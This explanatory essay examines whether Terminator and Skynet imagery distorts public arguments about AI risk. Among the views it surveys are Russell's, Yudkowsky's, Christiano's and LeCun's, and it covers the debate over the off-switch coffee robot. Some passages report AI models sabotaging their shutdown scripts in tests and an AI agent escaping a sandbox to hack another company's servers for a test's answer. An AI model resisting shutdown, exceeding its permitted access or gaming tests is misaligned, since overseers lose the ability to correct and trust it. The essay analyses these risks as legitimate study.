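# The Terminator framing of AI risk and the case that it distorts the argument

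## Skynet in the films and in news about AI

The Terminator framing of AI risk presents the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through the images, plot or vocabulary of the *Terminator* films. James Cameron directed the first film, *The Terminator*, in 1984. The villain of the series is Skynet, a military computer network that starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity. Skynet and its robots have since become stock references in journalism about AI. Some researchers who study the dangers object that the films misstate what worries them. Others object that the films frighten people about nothing, and a few writers think the comparison is fair. The dispute is partly about what happens in the films, which people tend to misremember.

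### The plot

Viewers of the first film learn most of what they know about Skynet from one conversation. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, has travelled back to 1984 to protect Sarah Connor, whose future son will lead the human resistance. While they hide in a parked car, Reese explains why a machine has come to kill her. A defence computer, connected to everything and "trusted to run it all", became intelligent. It saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other ...", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The survivors did not know at first who had started the war. In the copy of the screenplay on the fan site Movie script stuff, nobody in Reese's account tries to switch the computer off.

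*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds the attempt to switch Skynet off. An android that the resistance has captured and reprogrammed gives a fuller history of the system. Cyberdyne supplies computers that fly American stealth bombers without crews, and their perfect record leads Congress to fund Skynet. It goes online on August 4, 1997 and takes over strategic defence from human commanders. It learns at "a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware in the early hours of August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet launches its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

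In *The case for Terminator analogies*, a 2022 piece in his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes both speeches and points out that they give Skynet different reasons for attacking people. In the 1984 film, Skynet decides from first principles that people are a threat to it, while in the 1991 film people really are a threat because they are trying to shut it down. Much of the later argument about whether Skynet is a fair picture of AI risk depends on which version one has in mind.

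Early critics did not see either version as mainly a story about artificial intelligence. Paul Brians, a professor of English who studied nuclear war in fiction, wrote an essay on the two films in 1991 and later posted it online. *Terminator vs. Terminator* (Brians, 1995) treats them as films about nuclear weapons. Brians thought Skynet's premise seemed borrowed from *The Forbin Project*, an earlier film about a defence computer, and he saw both as Frankenstein stories in which the monster is nuclear weaponry. The first film annoyed him because it treats nuclear war as inevitable. He preferred the second, whose heroes set out to prevent it, and he quoted Cameron's statement that he wanted to make audiences think about "the unthinkable nuclear war". On this reading, Skynet is mostly a plot device for starting the war, and later audiences, who had real AI in front of them, made it the main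 theme.

The sequels kept changing what Skynet is. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes discover that they only postponed the war, and that Skynet is now software spread over thousands of machines, with no central computer to destroy. *Terminator Genisys* (2015) turns it into an operating system that links people's devices. By *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have erased Skynet from history, and another military AI, built for cyberwarfare, has taken its place. Brians had complained that the second film relies on an old cliché in which removing one scientist saves the world. Yglesias likes the third film for dropping this idea, since rival militaries would go on building such systems whatever happened to one laboratory.

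### Android, network and war

A writer who mentions "the Terminator" may mean any of three things. The first is the android played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, a metal skeleton under living skin, designed to pass for human and get close to its target. Reese's best-known warning, that it feels no pity and "absolutely will not stop", is about this android, not Skynet.

Skynet is the network that sends the android. It has no body in the first two films and is almost never on screen. It starts its nuclear war before the soldiers from the future are born. The films show the war between people and machines in short scenes of the future, in which patrol machines hunt survivors through ruins and prisoners in camps have numbers burned into their arms.

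The android dominates the films, so people remember it best. Yglesias concedes that its fights make up most of the running time, but he insists that the part about AI risk "has nothing to do with Schwarzenegger" and lies in the offscreen decision to launch the missiles. If someone says "Terminator" and means that decision, a listener will probably think of a man in a leather jacket with a shotgun instead.

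### Misaligned goals and "killer robots"

Researchers in this field worry most about misaligned goals, which are objectives that an AI system pursues and that differ from what its makers or users want. For example, a navigation app built to find the fastest route might send a stream of lorries past a primary school every afternoon. The app is working correctly, but its objective, travel time, leaves out something its makers cared about. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* treats Skynet as an example of the same problem, telling its history under the heading "Wrong performance goals".

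When an app misroutes a lorry, the result is a nuisance, and somebody can correct the app. The argument that misaligned goals could be far more dangerous in a very capable system also relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Suppose one system has the task of discovering antibiotics and another the task of winning at online poker. Both fail if someone cuts the power, and both do better with more computers, so a good enough planner with either task has a reason to protect its power supply and acquire machines. The thesis describes what would help a system reach its goal and leaves open whether a particular system would act on such a reason.

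There is some evidence that present AI systems can resist being shut down. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* reports that some AI models in tests sabotaged their own off-switches or rewrote shutdown scripts after learning that a shutdown was coming. Researchers at Palisade, which runs such tests, call this a "survival drive" and connect it with finishing the assigned task. Vice itself says the model "doesn't want to die". The films encourage this easy mistake of adding a fear of death to an explanation that doesn't need one.

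The phrase "killer robots" causes a different confusion, because people use it for two separate worries. One is about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision. Campaigners against these weapons popularised the phrase. They object on grounds of law, accountability and conscience, even if a drone works as intended and kills exactly the sort of person its commander told it to kill. The other worry is about misaligned systems, which pursue goals that nobody gave them. Such a system need not be a weapon or have a body.

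The films contain both an autonomous weapon and a misaligned system. The android is the weapon. Skynet gives it a person's name, and it finds and attacks that person without further instructions. It is also perfectly obedient. When the resistance reprograms one to protect Sarah's son, it protects him just as stubbornly. Skynet is the misaligned system, since it destroyed the country its operators had assigned it to defend. One machine can raise both worries, as Skynet does, but they call for different remedies. A treaty might stop armies from fielding autonomous weapons, but it would not make a system's goals match those of its makers.

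Headline writers freely mix AI weapons with machines that take over the world. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* is about weapons and military targeting, including Israel's alleged use of AI to pick targets in Gaza. Voxweb's *Killer robots far from being a realistic threat* uses the phrase of campaigners against such weapons, but is about machines that outsmart humanity and take over. It also credits the first film with the timetable of Skynet's awakening, which comes from the second. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has distanced itself from the Terminator idea, calling it "unlikely to become a reality in the coming decades" in a 2021 report quoted by an Agence France-Presse article on Digital Journal.

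### The imagery in the news

The same Agence France-Presse article calls Schwarzenegger's red-eyed cyborg "a seductive image, particularly for the media". Reason's *The Terminator*, a 2024 review of the film, quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman's complaint that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo". In June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, the headline of Euronews' podcast episode *Generative AI* (2023) presented the nuclear winter of *Terminator* and the robotic paradise of *Wall-E* as opposite possibilities.

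Media researchers would call this a frame, meaning a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its features prominent and hides others. A frame can do this without any false statements, through the choice of comparisons, pictures and headings. It is easiest to see when several newsrooms cover the same event.

Such an event occurred in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, where the agent expected to find the solution to a test, as PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains. On July 26 the Associated Press ran a long feature on the incident, which Fortune published as Kellman and Bahr (2026), *James Cameron tried to warn us*. Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr wrote that "Skynet Day" was the new shorthand for July 22, 2026, but named nobody who had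 used it. They compared the break-out to the velociraptors learning to open doors in *Jurassic Park* and to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Despite the article's label, Kellman and Bahr wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and they doubted that Cameron had meant to warn anyone, because the idea is said to have come from a fever dream. But their plot summary omits the operators' attempt to shut Skynet down after it becomes self-aware and before it attacks Russia. A reader who knows the story only from this article would suppose that Skynet attacked because it became self-aware. The omitted step is the part of the plot that most resembles instrumental convergence.

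About halfway through the article, Kellman and Bahr turn to serious concerns about weapons. They discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, and General Paul Selva, who in 2016, as vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He meant machines able to take and carry out life-and-death decisions before people have agreed on rules for them. The Israeli military says that its analysts check Lavender's suggestions independently. Whether or not they do, Lavender does a job that officers gave it, while the OpenAI agent alarmed people by doing something nobody had asked for. The article uses the same film title for both without marking the change of subject.

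The label also produced a factual error. A caption in ABC7's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), a reprint of the feature, dates OpenAI's announcement to the Tuesday of that week, July 21, so the break-in must have happened by then. Yet the AI-written summary in OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, dates the agent's escape to July 22. "Skynet Day" sounds like the day Skynet did something, so a reader, or in this case a program, may assume the escape happened then.

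Two days after the feature appeared, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) framed the same event differently. It discussed the hospitals, utilities and financial firms that might be attacked next, and said the attack took hours when a human hacker would have needed weeks. It presented policymakers and network defenders as the people who should act. Axios emphasized the attack's speed and skill, while the Associated Press emphasized the loss of control, and both were real features of the incident. The Florida station WJXT filed Kellman and Bahr's feature under Entertainment, while ABC7 filed it under Technology. The newsletter Outside Shot, in *Capability is not culpability*, complained that coverage in general had relied on references to HAL and Skynet, but this is one writer's impression, not a count.

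On September 10, Red Hot Cyber's *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic. The report opened with the android's speech from *Terminator 2*, this time including the shutdown order, and a picture of a humanoid robot in a ruined city. A day later, the Swiss site Watson published an interview with the AI expert Fritz Espenlaub under two titles. The title on the page was a question about whether AI can wipe out humanity. The title for sharing on social media, Crucitti (2026), *«Terminator-Szenario»*, used the film's name to attract readers to the same interview.

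On October 5, Euronews used the phrase "Terminator scenario" for its own interview with the AI specialist Reinhard Karger. The introduction to Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026) mentions warnings by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about the speed of AI development, and a growing number of experts who think AI could wipe out humanity. It doesn't mention androids, a defence network or missiles. Euronews ran the piece in eight languages, including Polish, as *Scenariusz z „Terminatora”* (2026). The phrase has come to mean human extinction through AI by any route, so readers must imagine the route themselves, and most rely on what they remember of the films.

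## Why Russell and Yudkowsky object to the comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, refuses to give an interview until the journalist agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator. He explained the rule to Danny Fortson of the Times of London around the time of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Fortson admitted that a recent review of the book had run with a picture of a Terminator robot despite the rule. Russell co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, and he believes that the technology could end in disaster for humanity. He objects to the pictures because he thinks they direct alarm at the wrong thing, not because he finds them too alarming.

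### Russell's own account of the danger

In a short statement for the New York Times in October 2019, which The Lowdown Blog reposted, Russell rejects the Hollywood plot in which a humanoid robot "spontaneously becomes conscious and decides to hate humans". His worry starts from the ordinary way of building AI, which he calls the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. An autopilot's objective, for example, is level flight. This method is tolerable while machines are weak, but Russell writes that "we lose" if people give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are.

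Russell had given the mathematical reason in 2014, in a comment on Edge.org. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. For example, a farm-management program might control how much fertiliser is spread, with the weight of the wheat harvest as its objective. The fertiliser washes into a river. If the last sack adds a few grams of wheat and kills the last fish, the program spreads it, not out of hostility but because fish don't appear in the objective. A more capable program would find more ways to increase the harvest by damaging the river, which is why he told Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council that smarter machines make the outcome worse when the objective is wrong (Woodson, 2020).

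Russell argues from instrumental convergence that the farmer can't rely on switching the program off, because a capable enough program would recognise that it can't maximise the harvest once it is off. In the New York Times he compared people who rely on the off-switch to someone who plans to beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves. The argument doesn't require the program to be conscious. Russell told Fortson that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back because he had no idea where to start. The program doesn't need a robot body either, since an internet connection would give it access to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure.

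Russell thinks the trouble lies in how engineers specify objectives, so he proposes that they build machines that are uncertain what people want. Such machines would ask before doing anything drastic and accept being switched off as a way of avoiding harm. A picture of an armed robot suggests other remedies, such as winning the war or never building the robot, and gives no hint that the objectives might be the problem.

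The Edge.org discussion that Russell was answering is a good example of informed people arguing against the wrong version of the AI risk argument. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier began it with a talk, Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*. He said that recommendation algorithms threatened people with "mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet". He also imagined cheap assassination drones, controlled first by teenagers and then by an AI, and concluded that the AI hardly mattered because the drones did the killing. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to "depose their masters", and attributed the idea to "alpha-male psychology".

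In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed with Pinker that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power. MIRI was concerned that taking over would be useful for almost any goal, even calculating as many digits of pi as possible. It answered Lanier that muscles aren't the reason humans rule the planet. Russell complained that many contributors had attacked arguments about "evil intent" and ignored the substantial ones. Only Lanier had named Skynet, so one can't blame the film for every misreading, but the position Pinker attacked is roughly what a filmgoer would expect researchers to hold.

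### Russell's campaign against autonomous weapons

Russell also campaigns against lethal autonomous weapons, which complicates his objection. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and congressmen and explode in their faces. Fortson thought this made the no-Terminator rule "a tad ironic". The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, lists one of his Financial Times articles in *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The article's headline calls for a ban on "autonomous killer robots".

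The two positions are consistent, though the vocabulary makes this hard to see. Russell told Woodson that he would like to keep weapons as "a separate concern", because they can be terrible without being intelligent. He worries about their scale, since a few people can launch a million drones from a truck if no human has to press the button for each killing. He sees one connection between the problems, which is that an AI system without a body might find it convenient to take over such a fleet.

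In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017), Russell recalled a senior US Defense Department official assuring him that autonomous weapons carried no risk of taking over the world like Skynet. Russell hadn't been worried about that, and he gave the episode as an example of the misunderstanding that led him to make *Slaughterbots*. When he showed diplomats in Geneva the film, which depicts the danger he was worried about, the Russian ambassador dismissed it as "just science fiction", according to an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

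### Ridicule and the pictures

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, has a more practical complaint. In March 2021 she appeared on the podcast The Weeds with Matthew Yglesias, who played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was real. Piper answered that the films had damaged work on AI risk. People picture robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns, they remember the time traveller, and they reasonably conclude that the subject is ridiculous. The blogger skluug, who transcribed the exchange, suspects that most people who reject the comparison are really trying to avoid sounding crazy. That embarrassment is a good reason to use the comparison carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the comparison is accurate.

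Yudkowsky made his best-known remark on the subject in a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*. He said that people on all sides of the debate were tired of journalists who illustrate every article about it with the Terminator. He added that nobody sensible on his side thinks computer chips will break the laws of physics and spontaneously start wishing people harm.

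He was right about the annoyance, but the two sides are annoyed for opposite reasons. In 2019 BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* collected complaints from AI researchers. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that superintelligent systems were very far off. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath wanted newspapers to show the developers' office cubicles instead. These researchers thought the films frightened people about nothing, while Russell and Yudkowsky thought the films obscured a real danger. Bengio has since moved towards Russell and Yudkowsky's view and become one of the best-known scientists warning about a loss of control.

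In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky also objected to the popular version of a story that he thinks he originated, in which someone puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and it turns the universe into paperclips. He calls such stories "Hollywood movie plots" because they depend on somebody being stupid enough to give the order. In his original story, the paperclip-maker ended up with a more or less random goal that nobody had chosen. He thinks engineers don't know how to make an advanced AI reliably pursue any particular goal. Natural selection "trained" humans for a single result, spreading their genes, and produced creatures with hundreds of other aims. Training an AI for one result might also produce a system with other aims.

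This conflicts with Russell's usual account, in which people put the wrong objective into a machine that then pursues it faithfully. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers can't yet put in the right objective either, so they couldn't yet build the machine Russell proposes, which stays unsure what people want. Both men are describing misaligned goals, but a reader told only that AI might "turn on us" couldn't see that they differ, or why the difference matters for what engineers should do next.

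### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky made his general case against the comparison in a 2007 essay, before any of these interviews. He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a question about the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called the mistake generalizing from fictional evidence, by which he meant treating events in a story as if they were observed cases that bear on what will happen. He argued that the films do subtler damage than making people believe they are true.

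Yudkowsky borrows a point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. That ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. *The Terminator* has a resistance and a long war because the plot requires them. Someone who used the film as a forecast would be mistaking a requirement of the script for a fact about AI.

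Yudkowsky thinks mentally subtracting the heroes isn't enough to correct for this, because a story doesn't come with probabilities. A forecaster can give one outcome 30 percent and another 45, or say "I don't know", but a novelist has to choose. In Yudkowsky's parody of a story with probabilities, a man boards an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45. Nobody could read a whole book written this way, so a novelist commits to hundreds of details without knowing anything about them. Afterwards, a short label such as "the Terminator scenario" makes those details feel like a single idea.

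Each detail needs evidence to support it, which Yudkowsky measures in bits. Each bit doubles the odds in a claim's favour, so a claim with 1 chance in 1,024, the same as correctly guessing ten coin tosses in a row, needs about ten bits to reach even odds. The table shows how quickly the required evidence grows for a plot like that of the films. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and each one assumes that everything in the rows above has happened.

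| Detail | Probability of this step | Probability of the story so far | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human control | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| It is a military network | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| It attacks with nuclear missiles | 1 in 8 | 1 in 128 | 7 |
| It builds humanoid robots to hunt survivors | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| The survivors win | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 12 |

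The probabilities multiply and the bits add, so an extra detail can never make the story more likely, even if it makes the film more convincing. The table also quantifies Piper's complaint. Someone is right to laugh at the full plot, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096, but that is no reason to dismiss the first row, which still has a probability of 1 in 4.

Yudkowsky's example is whether AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*. He calls this a 100-bit proposition, about as likely in advance as correctly guessing 100 coin tosses, or one chance in roughly 10³⁰. He says it would take 98 bits of evidence before the idea even deserved explicit consideration. The odds would then be 1 to 4, and another seven bits would make them 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to single out this possibility from the others, and a person who starts from a film has skipped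 that step. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the bits in *The Matrix*. The argument also applies only to detailed plots. The claim that a capable AI might resist being switched off specifies few details, so it needs far less evidence.

Yudkowsky also objects to how the first example is chosen. He compares it to a debate on gun control in which the host introduces one guest as a "shooting freak". Journalists, he says, ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* Euronews offered a similar choice in 2023, between *Terminator* and *Wall-E*. The guest can answer "neither", but by then the conversation is about robot armies and which side will win. It leaves out how many different kinds of mind an AI could have and how much depends on the way people build the first ones. Russell's meeting with the defence official went much the same way, since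 the question was about Skynet and the answer was "no".

Finally, Yudkowsky describes how people come to treat a film they remember as something that happened. The nuclear war that the *Terminator* films date to August 29, 1997 never took place. Yet when he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a historical precedent. He admits making the same mistake himself. In an argument about brain implants, someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel whose implants hadn't made him very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was discussing a fictional person as if he were a real case.

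### Priming and the objectors' own stories

This last step is the weakest, because Yudkowsky supports it with psychology that has since come into doubt. He writes that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, and asks how much havoc a two-hour film must cause. Psychologists call such effects priming. When other laboratories repeated some of the most famous priming experiments in the 2010s, including one in which students walked away more slowly after reading words about old age, they often found no effect. More modest results have held up, such as that people recognise the word "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor", and that an arbitrary number pulls their later estimates towards it. Yudkowsky had become more careful by 2018, when he told Harris that he didn't want to put absolute faith in a classic experiment on bystanders because of the replication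 crisis.

Doubts about priming weaken the essay less than one might expect. Its argument that each added detail makes a story less probable doesn't depend on priming, and neither does its point about who sets the question. Headlines show that people think of The Terminator when someone mentions AI, but Yudkowsky's only evidence that the film changes their estimate of the danger is his impressions of conversations.

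A more awkward objection is that critics of the comparison invent stories too. In his New York Times article, Russell imagines a climate-control system that reduces the human population to zero to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. In *Human Compatible*, a machine seeking a cancer cure gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials faster, and another uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere while repairing the oceans' acidity. These scenarios are as fictional as Skynet, and nobody has assigned probabilities to them either.

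The best reply is that an invented case can be useful in an argument if nobody treats it as evidence. Yudkowsky told Harris that he defends the paperclip-maker as a claim about computer science, whether or not it makes a satisfying narrative. To argue for it, he imagined a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips, and they would still grow food, do research and defend themselves. So competent planning doesn't require a sensible goal, and a machine whose final goal was to make paperclips could plan just as well. Readers can check each step without believing in the visitor, and the argument works just as well with digits of pi, which MIRI used in place of paperclips.

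## Whether Skynet is a fair picture of the danger

Skynet might illustrate the argument for AI risk as well as the invented paperclip-maker does, if the films get the steps right. In 2022, skluug and Matthew Yglesias argued that they do. skluug reduced the worry about AI to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The films start from both claims, so skluug thought researchers should stop telling people that the danger is nothing like *Terminator*. Yglesias took up the argument in Slow Boring and added a point about rival armies.

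### Skynet's motive

Neither of the two speeches about the war mentions anger or revenge, although critics often complain that Skynet hates people. Reese speaks only of a threat, and when the android describes the attempted shutdown, Sarah adds that Skynet "fights back". skluug suspects these critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a heated speech calling humanity a plague.

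skluug also calls the plot a case of instrumental convergence, which claims too much. Instrumental convergence explains why a system with some other goal would protect itself, so one has to know what Skynet's other goal was. Neither Reese nor the android explains that, and defenders of the comparison fill the gap themselves. Yglesias supposes that Skynet had an instruction to eliminate threats. According to TNW's *A beginner’s guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019), its makers programmed it to safeguard the world. Both are reasonable guesses about a defence computer, but a viewer could just as easily conclude that Skynet woke up with an animal's instinct to survive.

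HAL 9000 is a better example than Skynet. As skluug points out, HAL turns on the astronauts because they discuss shutting it down, which it believes would endanger the ship's mission. HAL tries to stay switched on so that it can achieve its goal of completing the mission.

### Where the films match the argument and where they don't

The films portray loss of control well, since Skynet's operators try to shut it down too late. Yglesias concludes that people have to get the design right before they build a dangerous system. He also dismisses the BBC article's reassurance that AI is a long way from controlling a robot body, because Skynet does its damage with missiles, which a computer can fire.

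Skynet is a single system that becomes dangerous very quickly, a scenario Yudkowsky and Bostrom have also described. Other researchers expect a slower loss of control involving many systems.

Yglesias also values the films for showing how military rivalry makes destroying one laboratory useless. He argues that if the United States banned AI research, it would hand the lead to China, and that armies would reject Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots may not harm people because they want machines that can kill. He concludes that somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe system. But he is too quick to rule out a ban, since he considers only a ban by one country. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their nuclear missiles even though they distrusted each other.

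Time travel is the most obvious difference between *Terminator* and AI risk, but the least important. As skluug says, nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator* wants to know whether a computer will send an assassin into the past.

The androids matter more because they suggest the wrong kind of danger. Matthew Butterick calls the idea that a hostile AI would build humanoid soldiers the "Skynet fallacy". He argues in *Domination* that this makes no economic sense, since such an AI would have simpler and cheaper ways to fight people.

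The long war is the most misleading part of the films. Skynet has a nuclear arsenal, a head start and factories full of robots, and it still loses to people living in ruins. skluug concedes that the two sides are too evenly matched and that the machines never do anything very clever, and would correct the picture by saying that the real danger is "worse than Terminator". The films also make losing control of an AI look like a terrible mistake that brave survivors can put right. If they can't, avoiding catastrophe depends entirely on what engineers and governments do beforehand.

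Self-awareness is a subtler problem. In the android's account, Skynet's self-awareness only frightens its operators, and their attempt to shut it down provokes the machine. But the scene also encourages viewers to think that a tool became dangerous when it became self-aware. Russell's argument doesn't involve a machine becoming self-aware. Someone who expects the danger to begin that way will watch for signs of consciousness, and may not worry about a system that shows none.

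### The Vox article and Christiano's correction

In 2019 Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote an article under a headline saying that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the Terminator and would be "creepier". In a post, skluug pointed out that the article began by misdescribing the film, claiming that people built Skynet to slaughter other people. Matthews replied to the post, admitting that he hadn't seen *Terminator* in a while when he wrote the article.

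The article had a bigger problem with its main source, *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The essay described two ways people could lose control. In one, people set AI systems to improve whatever they can measure, and the measurements gradually stop reflecting what people care about. In the comments, Christiano gave the example of engineers training a system to bring about results that look acceptable on video. Such a system probably wouldn't kill anyone, and the videos would still look fine after people had lost the ability to understand or steer what was happening.

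In the other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence, because systems that try to gain power and numbers tend to end up with more of both. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, and imagined society breaking down while highly persuasive machines kept advising people. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in a comment on the essay that Christiano's wording had led Vox to think the scenario involved no robot takeover.

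Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and partly blamed his own wording. He had meant influence over anything useful, with control of the military as a central example. He added that his second scenario, which Vox had used to reject the comparison with the film, "really is more like Terminator".

Christiano does not defend the comparison, however. He expected people to lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". Generals might give an order and find that the machines ignored it. The mistake would have been made long before robots were killing everyone. He also thought that picturing killer robots makes the problem look too easy. People ask how to stop an AI from killing anyone, which he thought engineers could probably manage, and overlook systems whose goals are wrong although everything looks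 fine. That is a better reason to avoid the comparison than Skynet's supposed hatred.

### Zador and LeCun's case against the fear

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, are among the researchers who think the films frighten people over nothing. LeCun had already complained about the pictures in press coverage, saying "It was always Terminator, 100 percent" in an interview quoted by The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*.

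In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Among our primate ancestors, clever individuals could rise in the group and have more offspring. Other intelligent animals evolved differently. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that no AI system has been through natural selection, so none needed to evolve a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

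They would rather people worried about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality. They write that even armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war would remain under human command.

The biological argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a desire for power. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* makes a similar complaint, tracing the fear partly to a Nietzschean "will to power". But MIRI had already rejected that idea in 2014, and Russell agrees that intelligence doesn't supply a goal. His argument begins after people have supplied one. Zador and LeCun also summarise the film as a computer that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war, which leaves out the attempted shutdown, the one event in the plot that would have raised Russell's question.

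### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell raised the question when LeCun posted the article on Facebook, in a thread that survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions change its situation with known probabilities and earn rewards. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best policy is always to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, and that no hatred or survival instinct is involved.

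Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person will switch the robot off with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1, which is higher whenever *p* is above zero.

Zador questioned whether this was the best solution. He argued that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural choice. An all-powerful robot, he added, could put a force field around its off-switch without hurting anyone. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

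LeCun thought the solution was to put safeguards in the objective. He compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" The table illustrates these replies with invented numbers. The person has a 1 percent chance of switching the robot off, retaliation has a 5 percent chance of stopping it, and the safeguard is a penalty of 10 for harming someone.

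| Version of the problem | Leave everything alone | Switch off the person | Block the off-switch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 0.99 | 1 | not possible | Switch off the person |
| With Zador's retaliation | 0.99 | 0.95 | not possible | Leave everything alone |
| With LeCun's safeguard | 0.99 | −9 | not possible | Leave everything alone |
| With the safeguard and a way to block the switch | 0.99 | −9 | 1 | Block the off-switch |

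Zador and LeCun are right that small changes can make the robot peaceful, but Russell is right that it still has a reason to stay on and will act on it if it finds a way that the safeguard doesn't cover. Engineers could also add a penalty for blocking the off switch, but then the robot might hide or distract the person trying to turn it off. They would have to anticipate every such trick, and a more capable robot would find more of them.

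LeCun also argued that once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to preserve itself. But tasks such as running a power grid or defending a country, which was Skynet's job, have no natural end. He argued that people could correct a bad objective by adding new terms to it, and that this would be easier than correcting people because engineers can alter a machine directly. But a machine that chooses its actions by its present objective has a reason to prevent engineers from changing that objective, just as it has a reason to avoid being switched off. He also proposed a second AI built solely to neutralise the first. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, pointed out the likely objection that the defensive machine could have the wrong objective too.

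LeCun's most interesting reply was that instrumental aims drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate each other. Russell's toy robot takes any improvement, however small, because it is a perfect optimiser, but real systems are not and might never act on a 1 percent risk. We can't determine from the mathematics how strongly instrumental aims would drive a real system.

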